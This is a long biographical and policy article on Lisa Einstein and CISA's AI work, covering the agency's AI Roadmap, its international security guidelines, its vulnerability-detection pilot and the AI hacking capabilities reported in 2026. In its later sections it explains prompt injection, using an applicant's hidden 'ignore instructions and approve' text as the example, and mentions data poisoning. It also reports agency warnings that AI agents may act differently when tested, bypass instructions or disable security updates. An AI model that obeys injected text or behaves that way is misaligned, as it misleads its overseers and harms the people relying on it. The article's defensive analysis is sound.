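# Lisa Einstein, CISA's first chief AI officer, on AI and critical infrastructure

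## Her career and the post of chief AI officer

Lisa Einstein is an American technologist who led work on artificial intelligence at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of the US Department of Homeland Security that defends civilian federal networks and helps protect critical infrastructure. She became the agency's senior adviser on AI in 2023 and its first chief AI officer in August 2024, then resigned in February 2025. Most of her public record dates from those two years, when banks, water systems and power companies were asking CISA for advice on using AI safely.

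### What CISA can and cannot do

Congress created CISA in 2018, during Donald Trump's first term, from an older office in the same department. Most of its remit is critical infrastructure, the systems a country depends on, such as power, water, banking and telecommunications. US law counts a system as critical if its loss would do debilitating harm to national security, the economy, or public health and safety. Private companies own most of these systems, and local governments run many of the others, especially water utilities.

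That ownership largely explains why the agency's powers are uneven. CISA can issue binding directives to civilian federal agencies, for instance ordering them to fix a known software flaw by a set date. It has almost no comparable power over a bank or a water utility. If an operator has a cybersecurity regulator, it is usually not CISA. Banks answer to bank supervisors, and large power companies must follow standards that the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approves. CISA offers operators warnings, assessments, advice and a place to share information about threats, but they are mostly free to ignore what it offers.

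The main exception is a duty to report serious cyber incidents. A 2022 law told CISA to write a rule requiring operators to notify it of them, and *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies* (Geller, 2026) reported that the agency was still finalizing such a rule in September 2026. The rule would require companies to tell CISA about attacks, but not to follow its advice on preventing them. CISA's chief AI officer could therefore advise a utility on using AI safely but could not make it comply.

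### Guinea, Stanford and two papers

Einstein earned a degree in physics and dance at Princeton and danced professionally for several years, according to *Lisa Einstein*, her speaker biography for the Black Hat security conference. In 2016 she joined the Peace Corps and taught physics to more than 600 students in a rural village in Guinea.

She then went to Stanford. The Freeman Spogli Institute's *Lisa Einstein to Lead Artificial Intelligence Efforts* describes her as the university's first dual master's graduate in computer science and international policy. She concentrated on AI in the first degree and on cyber policy and security in the second. While there she led a research team on emerging technologies and geopolitics for H.R. McMaster, a retired general and Trump's former national security adviser. During the COVID-19 pandemic she also helped organize a free online coding class with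 2,000 volunteer teaching assistants and 22,000 students.

Her research draws on her time in Guinea. GovCon Wire lists her as a co-founder of GNCode, which she and the lead author gave as an affiliation on a paper about speech recognition for people who cannot read. These people could benefit greatly from talking to a phone, but many speak languages with few collected recordings. In *Using Radio Archives for Low-Resource Speech Recognition*, Doumbouya, Einstein and Piech (2021) trained a speech encoder, software that turns sound into features a model can use, on 142 hours of noisy broadcasts from six Guinean radio stations. It did about as well at speech recognition as a Facebook encoder trained on more than six times as much clean English audio. They then used about 10,000 labeled clips to build the first speech recognition models for Maninka, Pular and Susu, which some 10 million people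 speak. Accuracy was 88% on a vocabulary of 105 commands, digits and names, which is enough to manage a phone's contacts but far short of general dictation.

In 2021 Einstein was among the Stanford students and alumni who helped Afghans at risk leave the country around the time of the American withdrawal. The second paper, *Prioritizing emergency evacuations under compounding levels of uncertainty* (Einstein, Moss and Kochenderfer, 2022), modeled the choice that marines faced at the gates of Kabul airport. When a family arrives, a marine must admit it or turn it away, knowing how many seats and how much time remain before the flight. The paper assigns each person a value based on US government priorities: 100 for an American citizen, 25 for an Afghan in the special visa category for those who had worked with US forces, and 1 for other vulnerable Afghans. An algorithm then computes the policy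 with the highest expected total value.

In 1,000 simulations, the computed policy scored about 12,100, while a rule of admitting only citizens scored about 5,300. Admitting both citizens and special visa applicants scored about 11,400, only 6% less than the computed policy, and anyone could apply that rule without a computer. Einstein and colleagues offered the model as a tool for training and discussion before a crisis, not for automating the gate, and urged great caution about replacing human decision makers with algorithms.

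Neither paper is about protecting AI systems from attack. Black Hat lists her Stanford research topics as trust and safety engineering (roughly, limiting abuse on online services), AI-assisted education, and decision tools for evacuations. The clearest link to cybersecurity in her Stanford record is the specialization in her policy degree.

### Three posts at CISA

Einstein joined CISA in 2022 as executive director of its Cybersecurity Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts who advise the agency's director. In 2023 she became senior adviser for AI as well. That year she also held a fellowship for younger national security professionals at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, according to CNAS's *Lisa Einstein*. She remained a part-time research adviser at the Stanford Intelligent Systems Laboratory.

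Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, set deadlines for much of CISA's AI work in this period. The order covered AI policy from safety tests of the most powerful models to the government's own use of the technology, and it gave CISA several tasks, including a test of AI tools that look for software flaws. Axios' *CISA names first-ever chief AI officer* reports that Einstein led that pilot, helped craft the agency's Roadmap for AI, and facilitated the first AI tabletop exercise between government and industry.

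The order also required agencies to appoint chief AI officers. CISA was one of the few that did not have to, Axios reported, probably because the requirement applied to whole departments and the Department of Homeland Security already had its own officer. CISA created the post anyway. Einstein said AI mattered enough to the agency's mission to justify a senior position "to institutionalize our work". The position would make permanent a job that had developed around one adviser.

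CISA announced two purposes for the post. The first was to govern the agency's own use of AI, which was already considerable. CISA had for years used AI to analyze threat data, process reports of security flaws and reverse-engineer malware. The second was to see that infrastructure owners and operators developed and adopted AI safely. CISA spoke of ensuring this, a strong verb for an agency that has to rely mostly on persuasion. Jen Easterly, the director at the time, called Einstein central to the agency's response to advances in AI. Einstein was to set up an office devoted to how CISA and infrastructure organizations could best use AI software.

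Asked what success would look like, Einstein told Axios that she would "empower every single person within CISA to understand their role within AI security". She did not say how she would measure this, but the goal suits an agency that works by giving advice, since a water utility with a question about AI is more likely to meet one of CISA's field staff than its chief AI officer. In the press release, she described a broader aim, saying that the critical systems Americans rely on would become safer and more capable if CISA succeeded. She said AI could speed that up, but only if everyone involved put safety, security and trustworthiness first.

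### The resignation

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on his first day back in office, in January 2025, and a few days later ordered work on his own AI action plan. The revocation did not by itself abolish Einstein's post, because the order had never required CISA to have a chief AI officer. The new administration's layoffs and hiring freeze affected her work more directly, ending CISA's effort to recruit about five people for her AI team.

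Einstein resigned in February. The fullest account is Nextgov/FCW's *CISA's chief AI officer resigned last month* (2025), which followed a first report in WIRED and relies largely on anonymous sources who knew of the matter. One of them said she left voluntarily amid the changes at the agency. She was a probationary employee at the time, a status that gives people new to a federal post weaker protection against dismissal. CISA offered her and other staff a deferred resignation, under which employees agreed to quit but stayed on the payroll for some months, and she declined. The same source said that CISA never placed her on administrative leave, though she took leave she had already scheduled.

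So the administration did not dismiss Einstein, but her departure was probably connected with the cuts, since she had just lost the staff who were to help her build her office. The account of her motives comes from one anonymous person, so it is unclear how much each consideration mattered to her. CISA declined to discuss her case. When asked about the AI office, a spokesperson told Nextgov/FCW only that experts across the agency were working on AI.

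In June 2025 the French-American Foundation named her to its annual class of young American leaders. Its *2025 Young Leaders* lists her as a research adviser at the Stanford laboratory, the part-time role she had already held while in government. News coverage up to early December 2026 names no successor at CISA, and no later job or public statement by Einstein has been found.

### The vacancy and the agency around it

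CISA had still not replaced her in May 2026, according to Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack*. By then, buyouts, budget cuts and departures had shrunk the agency's workforce by about a third since the start of 2025, and the president's budget proposed cutting up to 766 more jobs. A source familiar with Trump's thinking traced his hostility toward the agency to the 2020 election, which Chris Krebs, then CISA's director, had defended as secure.

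The timing was poor because AI models were becoming much better at finding and exploiting software flaws. CISA was not among the federal agencies to which Anthropic gave early access to Mythos, a model whose hacking ability worried officials. One industry source described the agency as "at the table, not in the game". Another complaint, more closely related to Einstein's work, was that companies no longer knew whom at CISA to approach with threat information. CISA has little power to give companies orders, so it relies mostly on its relationships with them.

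Axios also noted that some experts had questioned how well CISA protected critical infrastructure even before the cuts. The article does not name them or give their reasons, so their objection is difficult to assess. It is a fair reason not to assume that a fully staffed CISA with a chief AI officer would have prepared operators for attacks by advanced AI, but it is a weak argument for leaving the post empty.

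In the autumn of 2026 the White House gave a new body some of the work that would naturally fall to CISA, which describes itself as the national coordinator for critical infrastructure security. On October 4 Trump announced an AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, that would "coordinate the federal government's engagement" with critical infrastructure organizations, AI companies and civil society groups. Geller (2026), in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*, found no sign that CISA was involved. Eleven days after the announcement, the task force adopted its charter, which started a 120-day clock, and agreed to commission a report on AI risk from the president's science advisers. Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, lists cybersecurity and the protection of critical infrastructure as one of the report's three subjects.

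In early November, CISA was still absent from the announcements and public discussion of the White House's AI task force. In *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026), experts said the group could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without the agency. CISA staff may have contributed privately, though nothing public shows that they did.

Meanwhile the administration had begun to reverse the staff cuts. In June 2026 Markwayne Mullin, the secretary of homeland security, promised to refill about 600 CISA jobs and said the agency had about half the staff it needed. In September about 250 recruits were waiting for security clearances (Smalley, 2026, *CISA head says agency must change quickly*). By late November roughly 400 candidates were in hiring or clearance procedures, and at least 600 further hires were planned (Sabin, 2026, *Trump's cyber leadership shake-up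 comes at a critical moment*). These figures mostly count people who had not yet started work.

DiMolfetta (2026), in *Trump nominates Palantir security chief Michael LoSapio to lead CISA*, reported in November that Trump had nominated LoSapio, a security executive at the software company Palantir, after CISA had gone nearly 22 months without a permanent director. Senators of both parties opposed the choice. Meanwhile, acting director Nick Andersen was looking for generalists who could move from one problem to the next, according to Geller (2026), in *CISA looks to recruit general infrastructure security experts rather than sector-focused advisers*. Andersen told reporters in September that his hiring priorities were the operational, cybersecurity, infrastructure security and emergency communications divisions, along with regional field staff. He did not list an AI office, although he called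 the threat from AI a game changer on the same occasion.

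## The Roadmap for AI and the view that AI is software

In November 2023, two weeks after Executive Order 14110, CISA (2023) published its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence*, a plan for its AI work through 2024. The roadmap had three aims: to promote uses of AI that help CISA do its job, to protect AI systems from cyberattack, and to deter people from using AI against critical infrastructure. For the third aim, CISA planned mostly to assess risks, meet with AI companies and share information about threats.

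CISA divided the plan into five "lines of effort", each with several commitments and a proposed measure of progress.

| Line of effort | Some of CISA's commitments | Proposed measure |
|---|---|---|
| Use AI responsibly in CISA's own work | Keep an inventory of its AI uses; write workplace guidance on generative AI; test AI tools that look for flaws in government software | More responsible uses of AI across the agency |
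| Assure AI systems | Check that tools for software bills of materials cover AI; take an AI flaw through vulnerability disclosure as a test; write guidance on red teaming | Closer adherence to CISA's guidance |
| Protect critical infrastructure from malicious use of AI | Create JCDC.AI; publish material on emerging risks | Number of publications and engagements |
| Work with other agencies, foreign partners and the public | Write AI security guidance jointly with foreign governments | Share of AI guidance written with partners |
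| Expand AI expertise in the workforce | Recruit interns, fellows and staff; keep a contact for AI in each division | More AI expertise among staff |

Several of these terms come from ordinary cybersecurity. A software bill of materials lists the components of a piece of software so that a buyer can check whether a newly discovered flaw affects it. In vulnerability disclosure, someone who finds a flaw reports it privately so the maker can fix it before attackers learn of it. Red teaming means testing a system by attacking it. JCDC.AI was to be an AI group within the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, where CISA and companies share information on threats.

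"Assure" is more ambiguous. CISA noted that AI researchers use "assurance" to mean, among other things, that a system's results are valid, unbiased and explainable to a layperson. Security engineers use it to mean confidence that a system's protections enforce its security policy. CISA wrote that it intended both meanings, but its commitments on assuring other organizations' AI are nearly all about security, and it promised to look for bias only in its own uses of AI.

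Accounts differ on how large a part Einstein played in the Roadmap. Axios wrote that she helped craft it, while a biography from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI says she "led the development and implementation" of the plan. The larger role is plausible, since CISA says she had led its AI efforts since 2023. But biographies like this often draw on material from the subject or her employer, and the Roadmap names no author. She also discussed the Roadmap in public, including in a conversation with the security executive Caleb Sima that the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, released as *CISA AI Roadmap Fireside Chat with Lisa Einstein and Caleb Sima* (2024).

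### The argument from older software

The Roadmap treats AI systems as software and bases its central argument on a comparison with earlier software. Software makers often sold products without building security into them, which left customers to buy protection, install patches and absorb the losses. The Roadmap argues that the same could happen with AI in critical systems, so AI makers should take responsibility for security from the start. CISA calls this principle secure by design and was already urging the rest of the software industry to adopt it.

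Three months earlier, in August 2023, CISA had published *Software Must Be Secure by Design, and Artificial Intelligence Is No Exception*, by Christine Lai, the agency's AI security lead, and Jonathan Spring, a senior technical adviser. It made the engineering case for treating AI as software, calling it "software that does fancy data processing". Jen Easterly, then CISA's director, called it "the most powerful technology of our lifetimes", according to Nextgov's *CISA releases roadmap to guide its AI efforts* (2023). Both descriptions can be true, but Lai and Spring's is more useful to an engineer because it implies that much of the knowledge needed to secure AI already exists.

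In Lai and Spring's examples, programs that open AI model files should guard against hidden code, since some file formats can carry code that runs when the file is loaded. Those programs should also be written in memory-safe languages, which prevent common errors in how software handles memory. Flaws in AI products should get CVE identifiers, the public reference numbers security teams use to track them. Bills of materials should list AI models and the data they depend on. Lai and Spring complained that AI engineers had skipped many of these practices and so built up technical debt, the extra work that shortcuts create later.

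Lai and Spring acknowledged that AI has weaknesses of its own. For instance, a carefully altered image can make a model misread what a camera sees, hiding an object from security software. But an attacker can get the same result by breaking into the computer running the model and changing its output, using methods that criminals already know well. Lai and Spring concluded that AI-specific weaknesses matter mainly once the rest of the system is secure. This is a good reason to fix ordinary flaws first, but the AI-specific ones are not necessarily minor, and they become more important as the ordinary ones are fixed.

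Einstein made a similar case in October 2024, when she said that AI was repeating old software security problems and that models learn from insecure code written by people. Her remark about code adds to the Roadmap's argument, because a model trained on insecure code may reproduce its flaws in new software faster than human programmers could. The risk would then extend beyond AI products to any program that AI helps to write. Ordinary defenses still apply, because reviewers and scanning tools can look for flaws in the same way whether a person or a model wrote the code.

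She had spoken at Black Hat's AI Summit that August, days after her appointment. Mitchell (2024), in *CISA, DARPA officials see cyber advantages among the risks*, reported that officials from CISA and DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, discussed AI's benefits for security there and their concern about a "rush to market" with products that nobody had fully vetted. Mitchell attributed the concern to the officials collectively, so it is unclear whether the phrase was Einstein's.

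By then the view was a standard CISA message. *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Harrison, 2024), a slide presentation by one of the agency's state cybersecurity coordinators, has a slide headed "AI security risks echo traditional software risks". Einstein was a prominent advocate of the view, but Lai and Spring had set it out publicly before the Roadmap appeared.

### Flaws without a line to patch

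Ordinary security practice covers some AI failures well. Harrison's examples include a leak of ChatGPT users' payment data, caused by a bug in open-source software, and an attack on PyTorch, a widely used toolkit for building AI models. For several days in December 2022, one version of PyTorch depended on a component that attackers had compromised. A bill of materials helps with this kind of problem because an organization can check it for the affected component.

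The analogy is weaker for behavior that a model has learned from data. When a conventional program has a bug, a developer can usually find the faulty lines, correct them and send customers a patch. A language model's behavior depends on billions of numbers set during training, and no single number is the mistake. The developer can retrain the model or add a filter, but either step may only make the bad behavior rarer. Data poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with training data to make the model behave as the attacker wants, raises the same difficulty because removing the bad data does not remove what the model has already learned from it.

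Prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an AI system will read, is probably the hardest case for the view that AI is software. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David C gives the example of a recruiter who uses a language model to score job applications. One applicant includes hidden text telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve the application, and if the attack works, the model treats this text as an instruction.

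Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into, say, the name field of a web form, and the database carries it out. Developers can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the user's text to the database separately, so that it never treats the text as a command. David C argues that language models offer no equivalent separation, because a model receives instructions and data as one stream of text and predicts what comes next. Developers can train a model to give priority to their instructions or mark which text is data, but these measures only lower the odds of a successful attack. David C thinks prompt injection may never be fixed as thoroughly as SQL injection was.

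The Roadmap itself partly answers this objection. It says that AI systems "might differ from traditional forms of software" but that fundamental security practices still apply. Lai and Spring also wrote that some practices for AI were still being worked out. Prompt injection does not refute this modest version of the view, because David C's own advice relies heavily on established methods, such as limiting what the model can do, keeping logs and using conventional software to block dangerous actions. For example, a model that reads email from strangers should only have access to tools that those strangers could use themselves.

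The older expectation that a maker can find a flaw and fix it for good is harder to defend with AI. This matters for vulnerability disclosure, which CISA expected to extend to AI. Cattell and Ghosh (2024), in *Coordinated Disclosure for AI*, observed that people were reporting harms from AI with no structured process for disclosing or addressing flaws in algorithms. Even with such a process, when someone reports that a chatbot can be talked into revealing private data, it may be unclear which versions of the model are affected, or what would count as a fix if the same request works in different words.

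Prompt injection also complicates the claim that makers should bear responsibility. A model's developer can reduce prompt injection but cannot eliminate it, and the damage from an attack depends largely on what the customer has connected to the model. A power company that lets a model summarize public comments takes a much smaller risk than one that lets it change equipment settings. The customer therefore bears some of the responsibility, even if the developer fully follows secure-by-design principles.

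### The guidelines with Britain and other countries

Less than two weeks after the Roadmap, CISA and its British counterpart, the NCSC, jointly published *Guidelines for secure AI system development*, which dealt with this division of responsibility in more detail. The guidelines adopt the secure by design principles that makers should own the security outcomes of their customers, be open and accountable, and treat security as a top business priority. They also explain, as the Roadmap mostly does not, that the company providing an AI system should take responsibility because users usually cannot see enough of the system, or lack the expertise, to judge its risks. A provider that cannot remove a risk should tell users what risk they are accepting and how to use the product securely.

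People can still disagree about who the provider is. Many companies build products on a model that another company runs, so they are customers of one firm and providers to others. The agencies acknowledged that these chains make it harder for the end user to see who is responsible.

The guidelines follow an AI system through four stages:

- **Secure design.** The provider considers whether the task needs AI at all, works out how someone might attack the system, and restricts any actions the model can trigger, such as changing files.
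- **Secure development.** It checks its suppliers, protects its models and data, and documents where the training data came from and how the model might fail.
- **Secure deployment.** It guards the model against theft and tampering, tests it before release and prepares for incidents. Customers should get high-quality audit logs at no extra charge.
- **Secure operation and maintenance.** It monitors the model's inputs and behavior, and treats a major update as a new version, because changes to data or prompts can alter what the system does.

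Much of this would apply to any software, and the agencies aligned it closely with existing standards for secure development. But they also included a section on why AI security is different, which covers data poisoning and prompt injection. In this respect, the guidelines are more careful than the shorthand "AI is software."

CISA (2023) counted 23 organizations that co-signed the guidelines, and according to Harrison's slides, the foreign ones came from 18 countries. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI contributed, as did two Stanford research groups. The document credits organizations rather than individuals, so it gives no basis for attributing any of the text to Einstein. A launch statement published by the NCSC called the guidelines "an historic agreement" that developers must invest in protecting customers. However, the guidelines are not binding and set no penalty for developers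 that ignore them.

### What CISA delivered

The Roadmap's measures are little help in judging whether it worked, because most of them count activity. For instance, CISA could have met its target for protecting infrastructure by publishing more documents, even if no utility changed its practices. CISA admitted in the Roadmap that effectiveness was difficult to measure and said it would define more specific measures in its annual operating plans.

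CISA did fairly well if judged by its activity. It tested AI tools that look for software flaws, set up JCDC.AI, and held exercises that led to a playbook on AI incidents. It also describes its AI uses on a public page, although a 2020 executive order had already required federal agencies to compile such inventories. It kept its promise of international guidance almost at once, since the joint guidelines must have been well advanced when the Roadmap came out. CISA also lists later guidance with foreign partners, including *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, for organizations that run AI systems developed by others, and *Engaging with Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of threats for organizations that use AI.

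The promised guidance on red teaming appears on that list as an article. CISA's *AI Red Teaming* directly applies the view that AI is software, arguing that established methods for testing software also work for AI, with changes in technical detail. The list includes no account of a test in which an AI flaw went through vulnerability disclosure, so if CISA ran one, it does not seem to have published the lessons. The change of administration did the most harm to the commitment to build up a workforce with AI expertise, because the hiring freeze ended recruitment for Einstein's team.

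By April 2025, CISA had marked the Roadmap as archived. The plan's two-year term was over, and President Trump had revoked the executive order behind several of its tasks. But in September 2025, CISA's *Artificial Intelligence* web page still presented the five lines of effort as work that the agency "will implement".

### Newer guidance and no new roadmap

Work on bills of materials for AI continued after Einstein left. In May 2026 a G7 cybersecurity working group published a list, in seven clusters, of what such a bill should contain, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Cyber Agencies Issue New SBOMs for AI Guidance*. The guidance is voluntary. TechInformed reported that CISA advised using it alongside the general requirements for software, because AI systems are still software. CISA took part, but France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, congratulated the Italian and German agencies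 on negotiating the guidance, in a notice titled *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026).

In July CISA and its partners also updated their general list, *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*. According to ASD's ACSC (2026), Australia's cybersecurity agency and one of the partners, the list applies to all software, though AI may require additional elements. The Roadmap takes the same approach, starting with the rules for all software and adding what AI needs.

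Disclosure has also changed, though mostly not in the way CISA planned in 2023. In April 2026 Lindsey Cerkovnik, who runs CISA's vulnerability response and coordination branch, said AI companies should have a bigger role in the CVE program, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA*. By August the program had given OpenAI and Anthropic temporary authority to assign CVE identifiers to flaws that their models find in certain software, Cybersecurity Dive reported. This helps the program handle the large number of flaws that AI discovers, but it does not settle how to report or fix a flaw in a model's learned behavior.

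The most important recent guidance is about AI agents, systems that use tools and take actions with little human supervision. CISA (2026) announced it on May 1 with the US National Security Agency and agencies in Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (ASD's ACSC, 2026) describes AI systems as "fundamentally IT systems" and recommends managing their risks within existing cybersecurity frameworks. The view that AI is software was therefore still part of CISA's guidance nearly three years after Lai and Spring's article and more than a year after Einstein left.

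The same guidance also contains some of the best evidence against taking the idea too far. The agencies warned that agents may behave differently during an evaluation, bypass instructions to reach a goal, or hide flaws they have found. In their example, an agent told to keep a system running as much as possible might switch off security updates to avoid restarts. Such behavior seriously weakens the claim that ordinary software testing carries over to AI. A conventional program can also fail in use after passing its tests, but it does not normally change its behavior because it has recognized a test. Testers can still look for bad behavior in agents, but a good result gives them less assurance.

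The agencies advised never giving an agent broad or unrestricted access and using agents only for low-risk tasks that are not sensitive. This advice is sound on the evidence they present, but it may be hard to follow because, by their own account, agents already support important functions in critical infrastructure.

CISA has not published a new roadmap for AI. It released its latest agency-wide strategy, *CISA 2030*, on October 26, 2026. *CISA publishes strategy with eye on the next four years* (Starks, 2026) lists twelve objectives, including guidance on software security and the assessment of emerging technologies, but none is specifically about AI. Critics described deep budget cuts in some of the areas the strategy emphasizes. CISA gave itself 60 days to begin reviewing its core services, and that review could still lead to a new plan for AI.

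## The test of AI tools for finding software flaws

Executive Order 14110 called for a pilot using AI to help find and fix flaws in critical government software, systems and networks. CISA ran the pilot from late 2023 to early 2024, and Axios reported that Einstein led it. The Department of Homeland Security delivered the report on the pilot to the White House on July 26, 2024. The public account, CISA's *Pilot for Artificial Intelligence Enabled Vulnerability Detection*, is a short fact sheet that does not name anyone on the team.

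### What CISA tested and found

The team wanted to know whether detection products that use AI, including large language models, find flaws more effectively than products that do not. It considered only products available by December 31, 2023, and focused on newer types, such as those built on language models. The task needed a clear, testable definition of accuracy and had to be part of a service that CISA already offered.

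CISA tried the tools in a controlled environment and during security assessments of federal partners' networks. In a controlled environment, testers can plant known flaws and count how many a tool finds. They cannot do this on a working network, because nobody has a complete list of its flaws, but they can see whether a tool works with old equipment and unusual configurations.

CISA's main finding was that AI worked best at the time as a supplement to existing detection tools, not as a replacement. Analysts sometimes needed a lot of time to learn a new tool, and the improvement could be negligible. The tools could also be unpredictable and difficult to troubleshoot. A conventional scanner applies fixed rules, so an analyst can usually trace a strange result to its cause, whereas a language model may give different answers when it checks the same code twice.

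An AI tool can find flaws that a scanner misses without raising the total found, because using it takes analysts' time away from manual inspection. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a team's scanner finds 40 flaws a month and its analysts find another 10 in 80 hours of inspection. The team adds an AI tool that finds 5 flaws the scanner misses. If analysts spend 40 of those 80 hours learning the tool and checking its false alarms, they find about 5 flaws by inspection instead of 10, and the total stays at 50. The loss is temporary if most of the 40 hours goes on learning the tool, but it recurs every month if most goes on false alarms.

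CISA's fact sheet omits the names and number of the products, the sample sizes, and the detection and false alarm rates. Without these figures, nobody outside the government can tell whether the AI products found more flaws than the others, which CISA had set out to learn. A tool would supplement existing ones whether it found one extra flaw in a thousand or two hundred. It is also unclear whether the difficulties affected most of the products or only one or two. The published findings cover only detection, although the order also covered fixing flaws.

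### Human review and the choice of tools

In October 2024 Einstein argued for keeping a human in the loop, meaning that a person reviews an automated tool's output before anyone acts on it. She said AI tools "are not magic" and that organizations still needed basic security practice. She also advised them to start from the problem they wanted to solve, not from the tool. This advice fits the pilot's findings. Someone has to check the results of a tool that is sometimes unpredictable, and a team cannot judge whether a new product is worth weeks of training unless it knows which flaws it is missing.

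CISA's automated service for sharing threat information offers an example of such a review. According to DHS's *Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory* (2025), software checks each submission that organizations send to CISA through the service for personal information. If the software flags something, an analyst confirms or rejects the finding and removes the information if necessary. Privacy experts can review the work of both the software and the analysts, and their corrections help improve the system.

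Einstein also cited a tool for analyzing malware, apparently the one that DHS lists as Threat Focused Reverse Engineering. Analysts who capture malware usually have its machine instructions but not its source code, so they must work out what it does. The tool combines deep learning with formal methods, mathematical techniques for proving how a program can behave. DHS hoped that exposing attackers' techniques faster would force the attackers to keep reworking their malware and give analysts more time to hunt for threats.

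It is hard to tell how much CISA was using this tool. The archived inventory lists twelve CISA uses of AI and puts ten of them, including the malware tool, at the "initiation" stage, although Axios had described such work at CISA as years old. DHS warns that the archived page may be out of date, and a newer page from DHS (2025) counts 15 CISA uses. GAO, the watchdog agency of Congress, found in February 2024 that one of the two cybersecurity uses then in the DHS inventory was not AI. DHS expanded its review process that October.

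Most of the tools in the inventory do one narrow job, such as flagging unusual network traffic or sorting reports of flaws. This is consistent with Einstein's remark in October 2024 that no AI agent yet did all of CISA's cyber defense.

### What models could do by 2026

That remark was about the technology of the time, which has changed enormously since. In March 2026 Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026) reported in *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox’s security* that Claude Opus 4.6, a general-purpose Anthropic model, had found 22 flaws in the Firefox browser in two weeks. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated 14 of them high-severity. In April Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the model CISA did not get early access to. While testing it, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic and about 50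 partners had by then used the model to find more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in important software.

The method needs little expertise from the user. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) explained that researchers put a program and its source code in an isolated environment and ask the model to find a security flaw. The model reads the code, guesses where a flaw might be, and runs the program to test the guess. It then either reports that it found nothing or describes the flaw and supplies a demonstration attack. A second copy of the model filters out trivial findings.

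In about a thousand such runs, which cost less than $20,000 in total, Mythos Preview found several dozen flaws in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. One was 27 years old and would have let an attacker crash machines remotely.

The model was also much better than its predecessor at writing exploits, the code that turns a flaw into a working attack. Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit for flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine, which Mozilla had since patched, only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to look for serious flaws overnight and had a complete exploit by morning. The pilot's finding about the time needed to learn a tool therefore no longer holds for every AI tool, though checking the results can still take a lot of work.

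Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Mythos Preview on simulated attacks. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported a 73% success rate on expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which AISI estimated would take a person 20 hours. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and a newer version in 6 of 10. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat that trend by a wide margin.

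Public records of software flaws also show a jump. Epoch AI, a research organization, looked at reports from 21 notable organizations, mostly software and hardware makers. Those organizations reported more than 3.5 times as many high- and critical-severity flaws in June 2026 as in any month before the Mythos announcement. Part of the increase may have come from greater interest in looking for flaws.

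The pilot may still have been right about the products of 2023. CISA finished its tests roughly two years before Mythos Preview, when, according to AISI, the best models could barely complete beginner-level cyber tasks. The tasks were probably different too. Network assessments mostly look for known flaws and bad settings in installed products, whereas Anthropic's researchers searched source code for unreported flaws. But CISA's finding that AI was best used as a supplement is a poor guide to what current models can do.

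### The limits of human review

Einstein's advice about process has lasted better, although models now find flaws faster than human reviewers can check them. Claude models had identified 37,966 candidate flaws in open-source software by November 2, 2026, according to Anthropic (2026). Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of these, about a sixth, and confirmed 94.2% of those reviewed as real. Anthropic says human review limits how quickly flaws can be reported to the people who maintain the software.

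Anthropic's totals for May, which a post on a mailing list hosted by Openwall (2026) preserved, show how quickly the reports have piled up:

| Flaws in open-source software | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Reported without outside review | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knew | 97 | 629 |

In April, Carlini and colleagues said that contractors manually checked every report before Anthropic sent it, and warned that the company might eventually have to relax this requirement. Within weeks, Anthropic was also sending unreviewed findings to maintainers who asked for them, and these made up most of its reports. The maintainer, who is often a volunteer, then has to review these findings before changing the software. Several maintainers told Anthropic that they lacked capacity, and some asked it to slow down. So the pilot's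 concern about analysts' time applies even to a very accurate tool.

Diagnostic tools can automatically confirm some flaws, such as those that corrupt a program's memory. Carlini and colleagues had yet to see a false positive when they used one to check for memory errors in a widely used video program. Other flaws are harder to confirm this way. If a login page admits the wrong user, for example, someone may have to decide what the programmer meant it to do.

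CISA itself seems to be using AI more cautiously. In November 2025 its chief information officer, Bob Costello, said the agency had started with administrative work and document summaries and now wanted to try AI for faster penetration testing, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. MeriTalk reported that it was also considering more automated patching on low-risk systems. That is a sensible place to start reducing human review, because mistakes there do the least harm. Costello also echoed Einstein's advice to start from the problem. He asked what would happen if CISA stopped doing a process, and often the answer was "nothing", before automating it.

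By May 2026, CISA's largest gains from AI automation were in security operations, where it helped analysts sort real threats from noise, according to CyberScoop's *CISA boasts AI automation improvements to threat analysis, mission support* (2026). But Tammy Barbour, who oversees the agency's applications, said "we're still kind of in our infancy" and blamed old systems and workflows. Her account suggests that Einstein's remark about agents still held for CISA, though by then the reason was probably the agency's own systems as much as the limits of AI.

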